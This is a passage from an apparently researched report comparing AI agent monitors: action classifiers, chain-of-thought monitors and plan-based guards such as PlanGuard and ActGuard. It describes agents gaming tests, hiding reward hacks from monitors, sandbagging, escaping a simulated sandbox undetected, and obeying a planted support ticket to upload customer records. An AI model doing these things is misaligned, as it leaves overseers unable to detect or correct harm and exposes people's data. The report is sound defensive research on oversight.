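The 17% comes from about nine misses among 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic took the actions from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the set could not include a harmful action that everyone took for ordinary work. The 17% is therefore least reliable as an estimate for harm that is hard to see in a tool call.

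In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to clean up a proposed code change doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version that fixed this without making the classifier worse overall. Permission was evidently harder to judge than danger, even with all the user's messages available.

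Whether these error rates are acceptable depends on the alternative. Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts according to the March post, and 97% according to Anthropic's announcement in August, when it made auto mode the default. Most of the requested actions were probably harmless, but people who click "approve" all day tend to stop reading, a problem known as approval fatigue. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips the prompts. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual actions.

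Anthropic compared human approval with auto mode in a study of 1,053 paid testers, who did coding work without knowing what the study measured. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89%. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, testers refused 6 that auto mode allowed, and 110 got past both. Testers refused about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

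The testers weren't protecting their own code, so they may have been less careful than a developer at work. The commands were also obviously dangerous. The study is therefore good evidence that a classifier catches such commands more reliably than a tired person does, but weak evidence about calls whose harm depends on information outside the call.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system flagged in May and June 2026. A serious harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so part of the difference may come from the kind of work they were doing.

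More information about the environment seems to have helped the classifier miss fewer attacks. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it details such as whether a code repository was public. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across the attacks Apollo had shared and a set it had kept back.

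An independent test produced much worse results on ambiguous requests. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave Claude Code 128 routine maintenance requests, such as cancelling "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a system where jobs with similar names had to be left alone. The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something. The classifier missed 70.3% of the unauthorised actions that reached it and blocked 31.9% of the authorised ones. File edits in the project folder, which auto mode doesn't review, made up 36.8% of all the actions. With those edits included, auto mode missed 81.0% of the unauthorised actions.

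Ji and colleagues stress that these rates aren't comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets close together. They also tested the April 2026 version, before Anthropic gave the classifier more information. But their explanation is relevant to any monitor of this type. They suspect that the classifier reacted to how sweeping a command looked and did not check whether the user was entitled to change each target. To check that, it would have needed to know the state of the system, such as who owned each job, but it was designed not to see tool results.

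Auto mode has its best results against prompt injection. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. However, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09% with auto mode's checks switched off, so nearly all of the resistance came from the models themselves. The test also used a fixed set of attacks, and in August 2026 the researcher Rehberger reported a successful attack from outside that set, based on a small number of runs (*Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*).

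### Codex Auto-review

In April 2026, OpenAI released a similar system for Codex called Auto-review. Codex normally works inside a sandbox that limits which files it can change and whether it can use the network. It used to stop and ask the user before doing anything outside those limits. With Auto-review, a second agent decides whether to allow the action.

According to *Auto-review*, OpenAI's documentation page for the product, the reviewer reads the user's messages, the progress updates the agent shows the user, relevant tool calls and their results, and the action that needs approval. It can also look things up, though it rarely does. It does not receive the agent's hidden reasoning. OpenAI thus applies the action view less strictly than Anthropic does. Unlike auto mode's classifier, the reviewer could have read the planted ticket in the support-desk case, but it is also exposed to any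 misleading text in the ticket and in the agent's updates.

In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) measured Auto-review's recall, the share of harmful cases it catches. It caught 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions, which included unintended data transfers, weakened security and irreversible operations. It also caught 99.3% of prompt injections that involved running an attacker's code, leaking secrets or uploading data to an outside destination. Including the remaining classes of prompt injection, such as destructive deletions and data tampering, lowered recall to 90.2%. OpenAI's researchers often agreed with Auto-review's assessment that the cases it let through were not serious enough to block.

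OpenAI's result on overeager actions looks better than Anthropic's 83%, but OpenAI used synthetic cases and Anthropic used real ones. Trajectory Labs tested both companies' products on the same injections. Attacks against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time when Codex had full access and 5.83% of the time with Auto-review. The reviewer evidently prevented many attacks, but Anthropic paid for the test, which covered a July 2026 version that OpenAI has since replaced.

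Auto-review approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that OpenAI's own users had approved, which shows that it seldom blocks requests that users would approve. This is weaker evidence that the approvals were right, since people approve so many requests without reading them. Cursor, whose coding agent also has a mode called Auto-review, reports a higher blocking rate of about 4% of the actions its classifier reviews.

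The larger gap is the actions that never reach the reviewer. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review. Auto-review examined the other 720 and denied 7. The agent found a safer alternative for 4 of those and stopped to ask the user about the other 3. Not reviewing sandboxed actions is reasonable if the sandbox contains nothing valuable and lets nothing out, but an agent can still damage files it has permission to edit.

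Auto-review checks MCP calls, which reach other services, only if the tool's labels or the user's settings require approval. In the support-desk case, it could review an upload at one company but skip the same upload at another, depending on how the upload tool was configured.

### What fixed rules can catch

A monitor can also judge actions without a language model. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes an open-source firewall for agents. The program, Aegis, intercepts each tool call, extracts all the text from its arguments and compares the text with 22 patterns in seven categories, such as database attacks, access to password files and leaks of personal data. It then applies any policies the company has written. Aegis allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review, and keeps a signed record that reveals later tampering.

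Rules like these are fast and predictable. Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds to each call, whereas a language model often takes a second or more. Aegis doesn't read the agent's explanations, so they can't affect its decisions. In the researchers' test, it blocked all 48 attacks and 6 of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). All six were database queries that resembled an attack.

The perfect score shows that the patterns match the techniques they were written for. Yuan and colleagues took the 48 attacks from published catalogues and earlier benchmarks, in the same broad areas that the patterns cover. They acknowledge that Aegis may miss new variants. Even if the attacks had been a random sample of everything an agent might face, catching all 48 would be compatible with a miss rate of up to about 6%.

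The attacks also do not represent harm that resembles ordinary work. Most contained something recognisably hostile, such as a database command altered to destroy records, and only two were attempts to send data out. The support-desk upload contains nothing hostile, so Aegis would need a company policy on permitted folders to stop it. The researchers' plans for future versions include comparing a tool call with the agent's chain of thought and tracking how risk spreads when one agent's output becomes another's input.

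### A guard for agents with borrowed instructions

Some of the best experimental support for judging agents by their actions comes from a study of skills, which are reusable instructions for jobs such as publishing a picture or changing a server's settings. In *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave agents skills that contained nothing harmful, then sent the agents harmful requests. Across five models and three benchmarks, the skills raised the share of runs with an unsafe action by an average of 10.3 percentage points, and they raised success on ordinary tasks by the same amount.

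In one example, a user asked an agent to microwave a mobile phone. The agent recognised the hazard both with and without skills, but it refused only without them. With skills, it turned on the microwave anyway. This is a good reason to check an agent's action separately from whether it recognises the risk.

The researchers then added a guard, a language model that approved or blocked each tool call before it ran. It read the original request, up to 20 earlier steps, the full call and notes on what the tool does. It did not read the skills or the agent's reasoning. If it blocked a call, the run ended. The table gives the results for agents with skills, all of which used Qwen3-30B.

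| Benchmark | Runs with an unsafe action, without and with the guard | Ordinary tasks completed, without and with the guard |
|---|---|---|
| SafeAgentBench (simulated household jobs) | 86.7% → 44.0% | 70.3% → 67.6% |
| AgentHarm (tasks with online tools) | 30.7% → 6.9% | 79.0% → 71.9% |
| LPS-Bench (computer tasks through MCP) | 66.2% → 20.0% | 60.0% → 52.3% |

The guard greatly reduced unsafe actions without requiring information about what had influenced the agent. It also removed some of the benefit of the skills, though agents with both the guard and the skills still completed more ordinary tasks than agents with neither. But many unsafe actions remained. On LPS-Bench, the guard cut the share of harmful tasks that the agent finished from 55.4% to 3.1%, yet a fifth of the runs still included an unsafe action. A monitor may block the last step of a harmful task after allowing several earlier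 steps.

Zhang and colleagues tested the guard with only one agent model. The harmful requests in their tests came from the user and the guard read them, which is an advantage a tool-call monitor may lack. The guard didn't have to detect a harmful purpose that had entered through a tool result and no longer appeared in the text.

### When only the purpose or origin is wrong

The support-desk case is a harder test. Suppose the company uses a monitor with the same inputs as auto mode's classifier. It reads the manager's request to resolve the open tickets and then the calls that export and upload the customer records, but not the ticket itself. That is still enough to justify blocking the upload, since the manager said nothing about sending customer records to anyone and the destination is outside the company. If the orchestrator delegates the upload, the check at the handover can block it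 for the same reasons.

Anthropic uses this argument to answer the objection that its classifier can't see where an instruction came from. If an agent reads a file that tells it to send secret settings to an unknown website, the classifier doesn't need to read the file to catch the transfer, because the user never asked for it. The planner's phrase "partner reconciliation" can't mislead the classifier either, because the software removes it.

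Now suppose the manager asked the agent to resolve the tickets and send partners whatever they need for their monthly reconciliation, and the company has listed the partners' shared folder as a trusted destination. A genuine ticket and a planted one could then lead to the same export and upload. If the monitor's input is identical in the two cases, it has to treat them alike. If it blocks a share *p* of such uploads, its recall on the planted ones and its false positive rate on the genuine ones are both *p*. A more intelligent classifier would do no better with the same input. To separate the two cases, the monitor would need another input, such as the ticket itself or a record of who wrote it.

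Anthropic concedes a version of this point. If the user never named a particular job, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found the name in a query result or made it up. The company accepts this limitation to keep planted text away from the classifier. The ambiguous requests in the test by Ji and colleagues show how serious the limitation can be when permission depends on a fact that the agent looked up.

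A defender of the action view can reply that the company's permissions were too loose, and that a stricter policy would require the manager to name each recipient. Claude Code already has similar rules. An approval has to name both the action and whatever makes it dangerous, and the classifier should refuse some actions, including sending code or secrets to an unapproved destination, even if the user asks for them. Such a rule could stop a manager who is stealing the customer list without anyone having to guess at the manager's motives. But it would also stop an honest manager with an unusual request. If exceptions come up every day, people will go back to approving prompts without reading them.

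Another option is to restore some of the missing information about where a tool result came from, without restoring its text. Claude Code now lets a developer's own program attach a note to a tool result, and the classifier treats that note as information from the application. A company could use the note to record that a ticket came from an outside sender. This works only if someone has written the program and it identifies the sender correctly.

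Both companies present their monitors as complements to ones that read the agent's reasoning. Anthropic says an action monitor can stop a harmful call from a model that conceals its reasoning, while a reasoning monitor can catch a model whose actions look harmless but whose reasoning reveals its intent. Trębacz and colleagues recommend using chain-of-thought monitoring alongside Auto-review, and warn against relying on Auto-review to stop a model that is scheming, or strategically hiding its aims. Such a model could submit a request that looks harmless, or act inside the sandbox, where Auto-review never checks.

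## The case for reading the agent's reasoning

When the support-desk company gave its agent broad permission to send files to partners, a monitor that saw only the manager's request and the tool calls could not tell a genuine upload from a planted one. Supporters of reading an agent's reasoning think the missing information is often in the text that such a monitor ignores. Before exporting the customer file, the agent may write that a ticket asks for the records or that a partner needs them for a reconciliation. A monitor that reads this can find out what an ordinary-looking call is for before the agent makes it. The warning could come much earlier in split tasks like the one with the stolen passwords, where the agent committed to the fraud 43 messages before the harmful call.

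Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, explain why an agent might write down a harmful purpose. Developers train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and the training software rewards successful attempts. Training therefore favours reasoning that helps the model succeed. That reasoning is likely to be readable because the model first learned to write from human text. What the model writes also affects what it does next. If a coding agent writes that a job looks hard and that it will try skipping some tests, cheating becomes a more natural continuation than an honest repair.

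### Cheating on coding tests

Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in March 2025 on the company's then most advanced model, which was still in training. The agent had to add a feature to a program so that a set of automated tests would pass. Sometimes it passed the tests without writing the feature. This is an example of reward hacking, which means earning a reward by exploiting a flaw in how the training software awards it.

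Two of these hacks spread to nearly all the training tasks. One ended the test program before all the tests had run, and the other made the program skip tests. Both left recognisable text in the code, so the researchers could find them with a simple search and use the results to grade two monitors. Both monitors used GPT-4o, an older and weaker model, with the same instructions.

| What the monitor read | Recall, tests ended early | Recall, tests skipped | Recall, both hacks | Precision |
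|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls and final outputs | 40% | 80% | 60% | 81% |
| Tool calls, final outputs and chain of thought | 93% | 97% | 95% | 77% |

Precision is the share of flagged runs that contained one of the two hacks. The monitors checked for any kind of cheating, so some apparent false alarms may have been other hacks.

The monitor without the reasoning could see the offending code but still missed most of the early exits. A line that ends a program can have an innocent use, and the agent revealed the line's actual purpose in its reasoning. This also helps explain how GPT-4o could monitor a model much better at programming than itself, which is useful to developers who would rather rely on an older model they trust than on the new one they are checking.

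The 95% recall applies to two crude hacks that the researchers already knew how to find. The reasoning monitor also caught subtler cheating, such as placeholder code in places the tests barely covered, but its recall for those cases is unknown because nobody knew how many it had missed.

Developers may be tempted to use a monitor that recognises bad reasoning to train that reasoning out of a model. Baker and colleagues tried this with a less advanced agent, in coding tasks where it could edit the tests but had been told not to. The monitor in this experiment read only the chain of thought. Under ordinary training, the agent cheated increasingly often and wrote about it openly, so the monitor's recall rose to nearly 100%. In a second run, the agent earned its reward only if it passed the tests without setting off the monitor. It cheated less and produced more honest solutions, but still cheated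 at a significant rate, and the monitor's recall fell to almost zero. The agent would discuss sensible ways to fix the program and then alter a test so that it always passed.

A monitor that also read the tool calls could have detected the agent editing the tests, and Baker and colleagues acknowledge that hacks this simple escaped only because their monitor ignored actions. The experiment is therefore a warning against monitoring reasoning alone, as well as against training on it. The researchers recommend not putting strong pressure on the chain of thought, even if this means releasing a slightly less capable or more expensive model, a tradeoff they call a "monitorability tax". They also warn about milder pressures, such as penalising long reasoning to save money, or training a model to keep its reasoning polite because users will see it.

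### Measuring monitorability

Reward hacking in one company's coding tasks is a narrow basis for trusting a monitor. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) presents a much broader set of tests, from the paper *Monitoring Monitorability*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. It defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about an agent's behaviour. This depends on both sides, since an agent may write little of use and a monitor may fail to understand what it reads. The 13 evaluations, covering 24 environments, fall into three groups:

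- Intervention evaluations change something in the agent's surroundings, for example by adding a hint that points to one answer. The monitor has to detect that the change influenced the agent.
- Process evaluations use problems with only a few routes to a solution, such as a mathematics problem that requires a particular theorem. Experts list the routes, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
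- Outcome-property evaluations concern behaviour that the researchers can check independently, such as cheating on a coding task. The monitor has to predict whether it occurred.

OpenAI compared monitors that read only the chain of thought, only the actions and final answer, or all of the agent's messages. A proxy between the agent and its tools would probably do worse than the action-only monitor, because a proxy normally doesn't receive the agent's final answer to the user.

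The evaluations use a score called g-mean², which *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026), a paper on how training affects monitorability, defines as follows:

score = true positive rate × true negative rate

The true positive rate is recall, and the true negative rate is the share of harmless cases that the monitor does not flag. A monitor that flags a random share *q* of all cases has a true positive rate of *q* and a true negative rate of 1 − *q*, so it scores *q*(1 − *q*), which is at most 0.25. A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores 0, and a perfect monitor scores 1.

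The score doesn't reflect how rare harm is. A monitor that correctly classifies 95% of harmful runs and 95% of harmless ones scores about 0.90. If one run in 10,000 is harmful, that monitor will catch 95 of the 100 harmful runs in a million. It will also raise about 50,000 false alarms, more than 500 for each harmful run it catches. A monitor can therefore score well in these tests and still raise far too many false alarms for a company to use it to interrupt its agents.

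In almost every setting, monitors that read only the reasoning did substantially better than monitors that read only actions and final answers. When OpenAI let monitors of its o4-mini model think for longer, those that could read o4-mini's chain of thought also improved faster than those that couldn't.

Agents that reasoned longer were easier to monitor. Developers can therefore choose between a large model that thinks briefly and a smaller one that thinks for longer. The two can be about equally capable, and the smaller one is easier to monitor but uses more computing power. OpenAI studied this trade-off with a family of models whose initial training differed in scale by a factor of about 100. It trained each model only once, so chance may account for some of the differences.

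A monitor can also get more text by asking for it. OpenAI asked models follow-up questions after they had answered, such as whether they had made meaningful use of a hint or done anything "sketchy". The models still had their earlier reasoning available. The questions helped most when the original reasoning was short, and asking repeatedly helped further. Monitors benefited less when they had only the model's reply and not the reasoning behind it, so the models revealed less in their replies than in their reasoning. OpenAI regards these results as preliminary, but the method is practical because a company has to pay for it only when it has a reason to look more closely.

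OpenAI found very low monitorability in one test, Scruples, which examines sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users to please them. A sycophantic model gives way to someone else's words without writing in its reasoning that it has done so. An agent that obeys a planted ticket may be doing much the same.

### Weaknesses in the tests

In April 2026, *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues) released most of the datasets and corrected a statistical problem in the intervention tests. Suppose a hint raises a model's chance of giving a particular answer from 20% to 50%. At least 60% of those answers (30 out of every 50) are then due to the hint, although nobody can tell which ones. This calculation makes sense only if the hint really had an effect. OpenAI had originally kept every question on which the hint appeared to have a positive effect, but a hint that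 does nothing will appear to have one about half the time because of random variation.

The new method collects 30 responses with the hint and 30 without it. It uses 60% of them to decide whether the effect is large enough to trust and the rest to calculate the score, so a lucky sample can't both qualify a question and inflate its score. The correction changed one finding. In a test of sandbagging (deliberately performing badly), monitorability had appeared to drop late in a training run. With the new method, too few questions showed a real effect for OpenAI to report a score, and the drop turned out to be noise.

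Researchers who have worked with the released tests see other problems. A hint that influences one model may not influence another, so the filter can leave each model with a different set of questions, sometimes very few, which makes it risky to compare two models' scores. In a process test, a model may find a valid solution that the experts didn't list, and the monitor then scores lower for failing to find a listed one.

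The outcome-property tests include coding tasks meant to be impossible without cheating. Their designers set a limit on length or running time far below what a reference solution needs. But a capable model can sometimes meet the limit honestly. In other cases the limit is so low that the model decides it is a typo, says so and changes the limit. Whether that counts as cheating is debatable, and the monitor's score depends on the answer.

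The critics also object more broadly that only the outcome-property tests measure whether a monitor detects misbehaviour, while the others measure how fully a model reports its influences and its steps. That objection is fair if the concern is an agent that cheats or schemes. For planted instructions, the intervention tests may be more relevant, because a planted ticket changes the agent's surroundings and the monitor needs to detect that the ticket changed what the agent did. However, a hint in an exam question is a poor substitute for a ticket that an agent read twenty steps earlier.

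In the system cards, or safety documents, for its new reasoning models, OpenAI reports results from the tests, and at least one other developer has used the tests. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compared Beam with GLM-5.3-Flash, which was chosen partly because it shows its full chain of thought. The report found the two models equally monitorable on the process tasks.

### Monitoring agents at work inside OpenAI

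OpenAI also monitors the reasoning of agents that its own staff use. In March 2026, it described a system that had covered tens of millions of records of internal coding work over five months. According to IT Brief UK, about 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity. Many came from staff deliberately testing the system. No real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious cases such as coherent scheming. The monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately and found others that people might have missed.

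A 5% false positive rate on at least ten million records would have produced around half a million alerts. The total of 1,000 shows that this kind of monitor can check a very large amount of work without overwhelming its reviewers, at least for alerts of moderate severity and above.

The monitor's recall is much harder to judge. Employees can report only what they notice, so a perfect match with their reports is little evidence that the monitor catches harm that looks like ordinary work. The same problem applies to Anthropic's 52 overeager actions. The monitor may have raised no top-level alerts because no agent schemed, or because it missed the scheming.

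A company can't tell what its monitors miss by looking at its own alerts. monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, propose that independent evaluators work inside AI companies and test specific claims, including that monitors cover every internal use of agents and would detect an agent that had gone rogue. They describe AI monitors as the main oversight of agents deployed inside AI companies and note several incidents in the past year. Apollo Research has announced a first pilot with OpenAI.

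### What an agent can leave unwritten

The title of Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) warns against treating a chain of thought as a full account. Researchers call reasoning faithful if it accurately represents how the model reached its answer, and no current method can fully establish that it does.

Guan and colleagues argue that a monitor doesn't need a complete account of the agent's reasoning. A model may leave 2 × 2 = 4 out of a long multiplication, and a monitor that can also do that step itself can still follow the working. Baker and colleagues define the requirement more precisely by relating it to the property that the monitor must predict, such as whether the agent cheated. The reasoning is faithful with respect to that property if it contains all the information relevant to predicting it. A monitor fails if the reasoning lacks that information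 or contains it in a form the monitor can't interpret.

Supporters of reasoning monitors often argue that a model needs to write in order to do anything difficult, so a complicated harmful plan should appear in its reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) challenges this. The paper examines whether a monitor can identify the key factors that influenced an answer, and it reports failures even when the model needed its chain of thought to reach the answer. A model may write out the working it needs but omit what led it to its conclusion. For example, an agent could write a page on how to export and format a customer file without mentioning the sentence in the ticket that prompted the export.

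Models also need to write less than they used to. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how difficult a mathematics problem models could solve without writing out their working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The previous best was about 6 minutes. These times estimate difficulty, and a mathematics problem differs from a long job with many tools. But uploading a file to the wrong folder takes far less thought than either, so the argument from necessity offers little protection in the support-desk case.

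### How training changes what models write

Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives a newer example of the danger that Baker and colleagues described. In one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. During the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent, while the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

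Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) about the run, which was small and did not contribute to any released model. Features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common even as the hacking vocabulary declined, so anyone who judged the model by its vocabulary would have thought that training was reducing the hacking. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled, while hacks that the model did mention fell by only about a tenth.

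In a similar run without access to the reasoning, the frequency of hacking terms stayed about the same throughout, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. At the end of Google's run, the model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its hacks, whereas OpenAI's monitor caught almost none. OpenAI had rewarded its agent specifically for getting past a monitor, and this stronger pressure may explain the difference. Both results concern reward hacking, and neither shows how often released models omit their reasons for other kinds of action.

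An agent might also hide its purpose deliberately, even without such a penalty in training. It would have to control what it writes in its chain of thought while still using it to solve the task. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* tested whether models can do this on request. Its evaluation, CoT-Control, pairs each of more than 13,000 ordinary problems with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to avoid certain keywords or use only lowercase letters. The 13 models tested complied between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. Models often noticed in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction but continued anyway.

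Larger models had somewhat more control over their reasoning, as did models that had been told about monitoring. Control decreased with longer reasoning. In one small open model, compliance fell more than tenfold during reinforcement learning. OpenAI concluded that control over reasoning was unlikely to be a major risk to monitoring at that time. It acknowledged that following an instruction about lowercase letters is only a stand-in for the ability of a model with harmful aims of its own to disguise them.

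Later results are less reassuring. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro had much stronger control than OpenAI's models, and that nobody knew this when Google released it because the test didn't exist yet. AISI found that recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving out specified content, though they still struggle to do this over tens of thousands of words. AISI told the models what to omit, so its test doesn't show how often they would omit content unprompted.

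OpenAI has also revised its outlook. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026) reports that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over its reasoning. It also reports that better initial training and some design changes increase how much a model can do without writing out its reasoning. The report concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more intelligent. This qualifies OpenAI's earlier findings that one model's control over its reasoning fell tenfold during training and that reinforcement learning did not noticeably damage monitorability in two of its large training runs in 2025.

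The link between control and monitorability is uncertain. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared the two across 12 models and found that the relationship depended on both the instruction and the evaluation. Whether a model can avoid a keyword doesn't establish how easy it is to monitor or whether it is hiding anything.

Ignoring the agent's reasoning is still no safer, because monitors that check only actions are also becoming less effective. AISI asked models to try to escape a simulated sandbox while a monitor read their actions but not their reasoning. In the least protected version, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alert in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with below 15% for models tested earlier. It refused to try in 64% of its runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all its runs. AISI tested a pre-release version of the model with its safeguards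 switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) presents these results as part of a general decline. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening faster than they had expected. Mills notes in *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) that a model can become harder to monitor even as its behaviour improves. The decline therefore doesn't mean that newer models do more harm, but it leaves developers with less evidence for checking whether they do.

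### When the agent sees nothing wrong

Reward hacking is unusually easy to detect by reading an agent's reasoning. The agent knows what the task requires and has to work out a way around it, so its reasoning is likely to contain some sign of the conflict. An agent that has accepted a planted instruction as part of its job has no such conflict, so its reasoning won't contain that sign.

In the support-desk case, the agent might write, "The ticket asks for the current customer file for reconciliation. I'll export the active accounts and share them." Nothing in this is deceptive or hostile, so a monitor that looks for signs of bad intent would probably let it pass. The businesslike tone might even make the monitor less likely to flag it. Brodsky (2026) reports in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* on research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning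 is the main clue that something has gone wrong.

Yet the first sentence does show that the idea came from a ticket, which is the fact the monitor needs. A monitor instructed to check who wanted the records and whether that person was entitled to them could use this fact. The monitor's instructions may therefore matter as much as its access to the reasoning. In a follow-up, this agent might honestly answer no if asked whether it had done anything "sketchy", but asking which message requested the records might get a useful answer. OpenAI's experiments included general and specific questions, but its published account doesn't cover planted instructions of this kind.

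The agent may not mention the ticket. If the planner has already written "partner reconciliation", later reasoning can start from that phrase and deal only with file formats and folders. The sub-agent that performs the upload never received the ticket, so its reasoning would not mention it even if that reasoning were perfectly faithful. A monitor would have to read the reasoning from when the first agent opened the ticket, and that agent would have to have written down the connection.

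The other sources of harm appear differently in the agent's reasoning. An overeager agent may write that it found a credential and will use it to save time. Even though the tone is helpful, a monitor can compare that plan with what the user permitted. A malicious manager's purpose may appear only if the manager revealed it or the agent guessed it. A model with its own aims would have the most to reveal and the strongest reason to hide it, so monitoring it depends heavily on models' limited ability to control what they write.

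## The case for checking actions against the user's request

An agent that has accepted a planted instruction may describe it as ordinary work, so a monitor that looks for bad intent in the agent's words may find none. Some researchers therefore use monitors that infer from the user's request what the agent should do, then compare each proposed tool call with that expectation. If nothing in the request explains an upload, the monitor can block it without having to judge the agent's intent.

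Claude Code's auto mode does something similar when it checks whether the user authorised a call. But its classifier receives the call before checking for permission, and in most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it wrongly concluded that the user had given permission. A monitor that predicts which actions to expect before it receives the call might be less prone to this error.

The comparison needs the original request, which a proxy or a monitor attached to a sub-agent may never receive.

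### A reference plan made in isolation

Gong and Deng (2026), in *PlanGuard*, give the job of forming the expectation to a separate planner. It receives the user's instruction and the list of tools, but no emails, web pages or other tool results. Its output is a reference set of tool calls:

S = P(I, T)

Here P is the isolated planner, I is the user's instruction and T is the set of tool definitions. Text that an attacker plants in a tool result can't change S, because the planner never reads it. When the agent proposes a call, PlanGuard applies three rules:

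- If S contains the same tool with the same arguments, the call runs.
- If S does not contain the tool at all, PlanGuard blocks the call.
- If S contains the tool with different arguments, a second model decides. It reads the user's instruction, the reference set, the proposed call and the agent's stated reason for making it.

The second model is there because language models can write the same thing in different ways. For example, the planner may write a date as "last_week" and the agent may write it as "lastweek", which a strict comparison would treat as a mismatch.

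Gong and Deng tested PlanGuard on InjecAgent, a benchmark of 1,054 prompt injections. They told the agent, which ran on DeepSeek-V3.2, to obey any command it found in a tool result, so that the model's own resistance to injections would not hide the effect of the defence. Without PlanGuard, attacks meant to do direct harm, such as transferring money, succeeded 56.90% of the time, and attacks meant to steal data succeeded 88.67% of the time. With PlanGuard, none succeeded. The strict comparison alone also stopped every attack, but it raised false alarms in 27.00% of harmless cases in the first group and 38.01% in the second. Adding the second model cut those rates to 0.97% and 3.28%.

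The perfect score follows largely from the design. InjecAgent has 17 tools for user tasks and 62 for attacks, so most attacks probably called for a tool that the user's task didn't need, and PlanGuard automatically blocks any such call. The score is weaker evidence about attacks that use the right tool with the wrong recipient, which go to the second model. That model also reads the agent's stated reason, which the planted text may have influenced. Anthropic removes this kind of text from its classifier's input. Gong and Deng argue that an attacker who knew the design would still struggle to mislead the second model, but they did not test this.

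### PlanGuard and the support ticket

In the support-desk case, an isolated planner would receive only the manager's request and a list of tools, not the planted ticket or the phrase "partner reconciliation". It would probably list reading tickets, looking up accounts and replying to customers. Nothing in the request would lead it to list a bulk export or an upload to another firm, so PlanGuard would block both.

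But the planner has to predict which tools the tickets will require. If it left out the refund tool and a customer was owed a refund, PlanGuard would block the refund. The planner could instead list every tool that a ticket might require, but that list might include the upload tool.

The comparison becomes even weaker if the manager adds that partners should get whatever they need for their monthly reconciliation. The planner can now list the upload tool, but it can't fill in the file or the folder, because those details are in the tickets. Genuine and planted uploads would both go to the second model, along with the agent's explanation that a partner needs the file. Gong and Deng acknowledge this limit with the example "Pay the bill in the email", from which the planner can infer that a payment is due but not the amount or recipient.

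### Predicting only the next tool

It is hard to plan a whole task correctly in advance, because an agent learns what to do partly from what it finds. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) measured this with three models in *ActGuard*. Even without an attack, a plan for the whole task matched what the agent actually did only 10% to 16% of the time. Predictions of the next tool were right 59% to 72% of the time, although predicting one step is easier than predicting all of them.

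ActGuard therefore asks the agent, each time it proposes a call, to name one to three tools it will probably need next. If the agent then chooses a different tool, ActGuard doesn't block it. It searches earlier tool results for the passages most closely related to the call and estimates how much each one pushed the agent towards the unexpected tool. For a passage *s*, an unexpected tool *f* and the likeliest expected tool *g*, the score is:

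Δ(s) = [log P(f with s) − log P(f without s)] / |f| − [log P(g with s) − log P(g without s)] / |g|

P is the probability that a small model assigns to the tool's name, and |f| and |g| are the lengths of the two names in tokens, the pieces of text a model processes. Suppose both names are one token long, and a sentence in the ticket raises the log-probability of the upload tool by 2 and lowers that of the reply tool by 1. The sentence scores 2 − (−1) = 3. ActGuard sends any passage that scores above zero to a verifier model, which checks whether it is a planted instruction. If it is, ActGuard hides the passage and prompts the agent to choose again.

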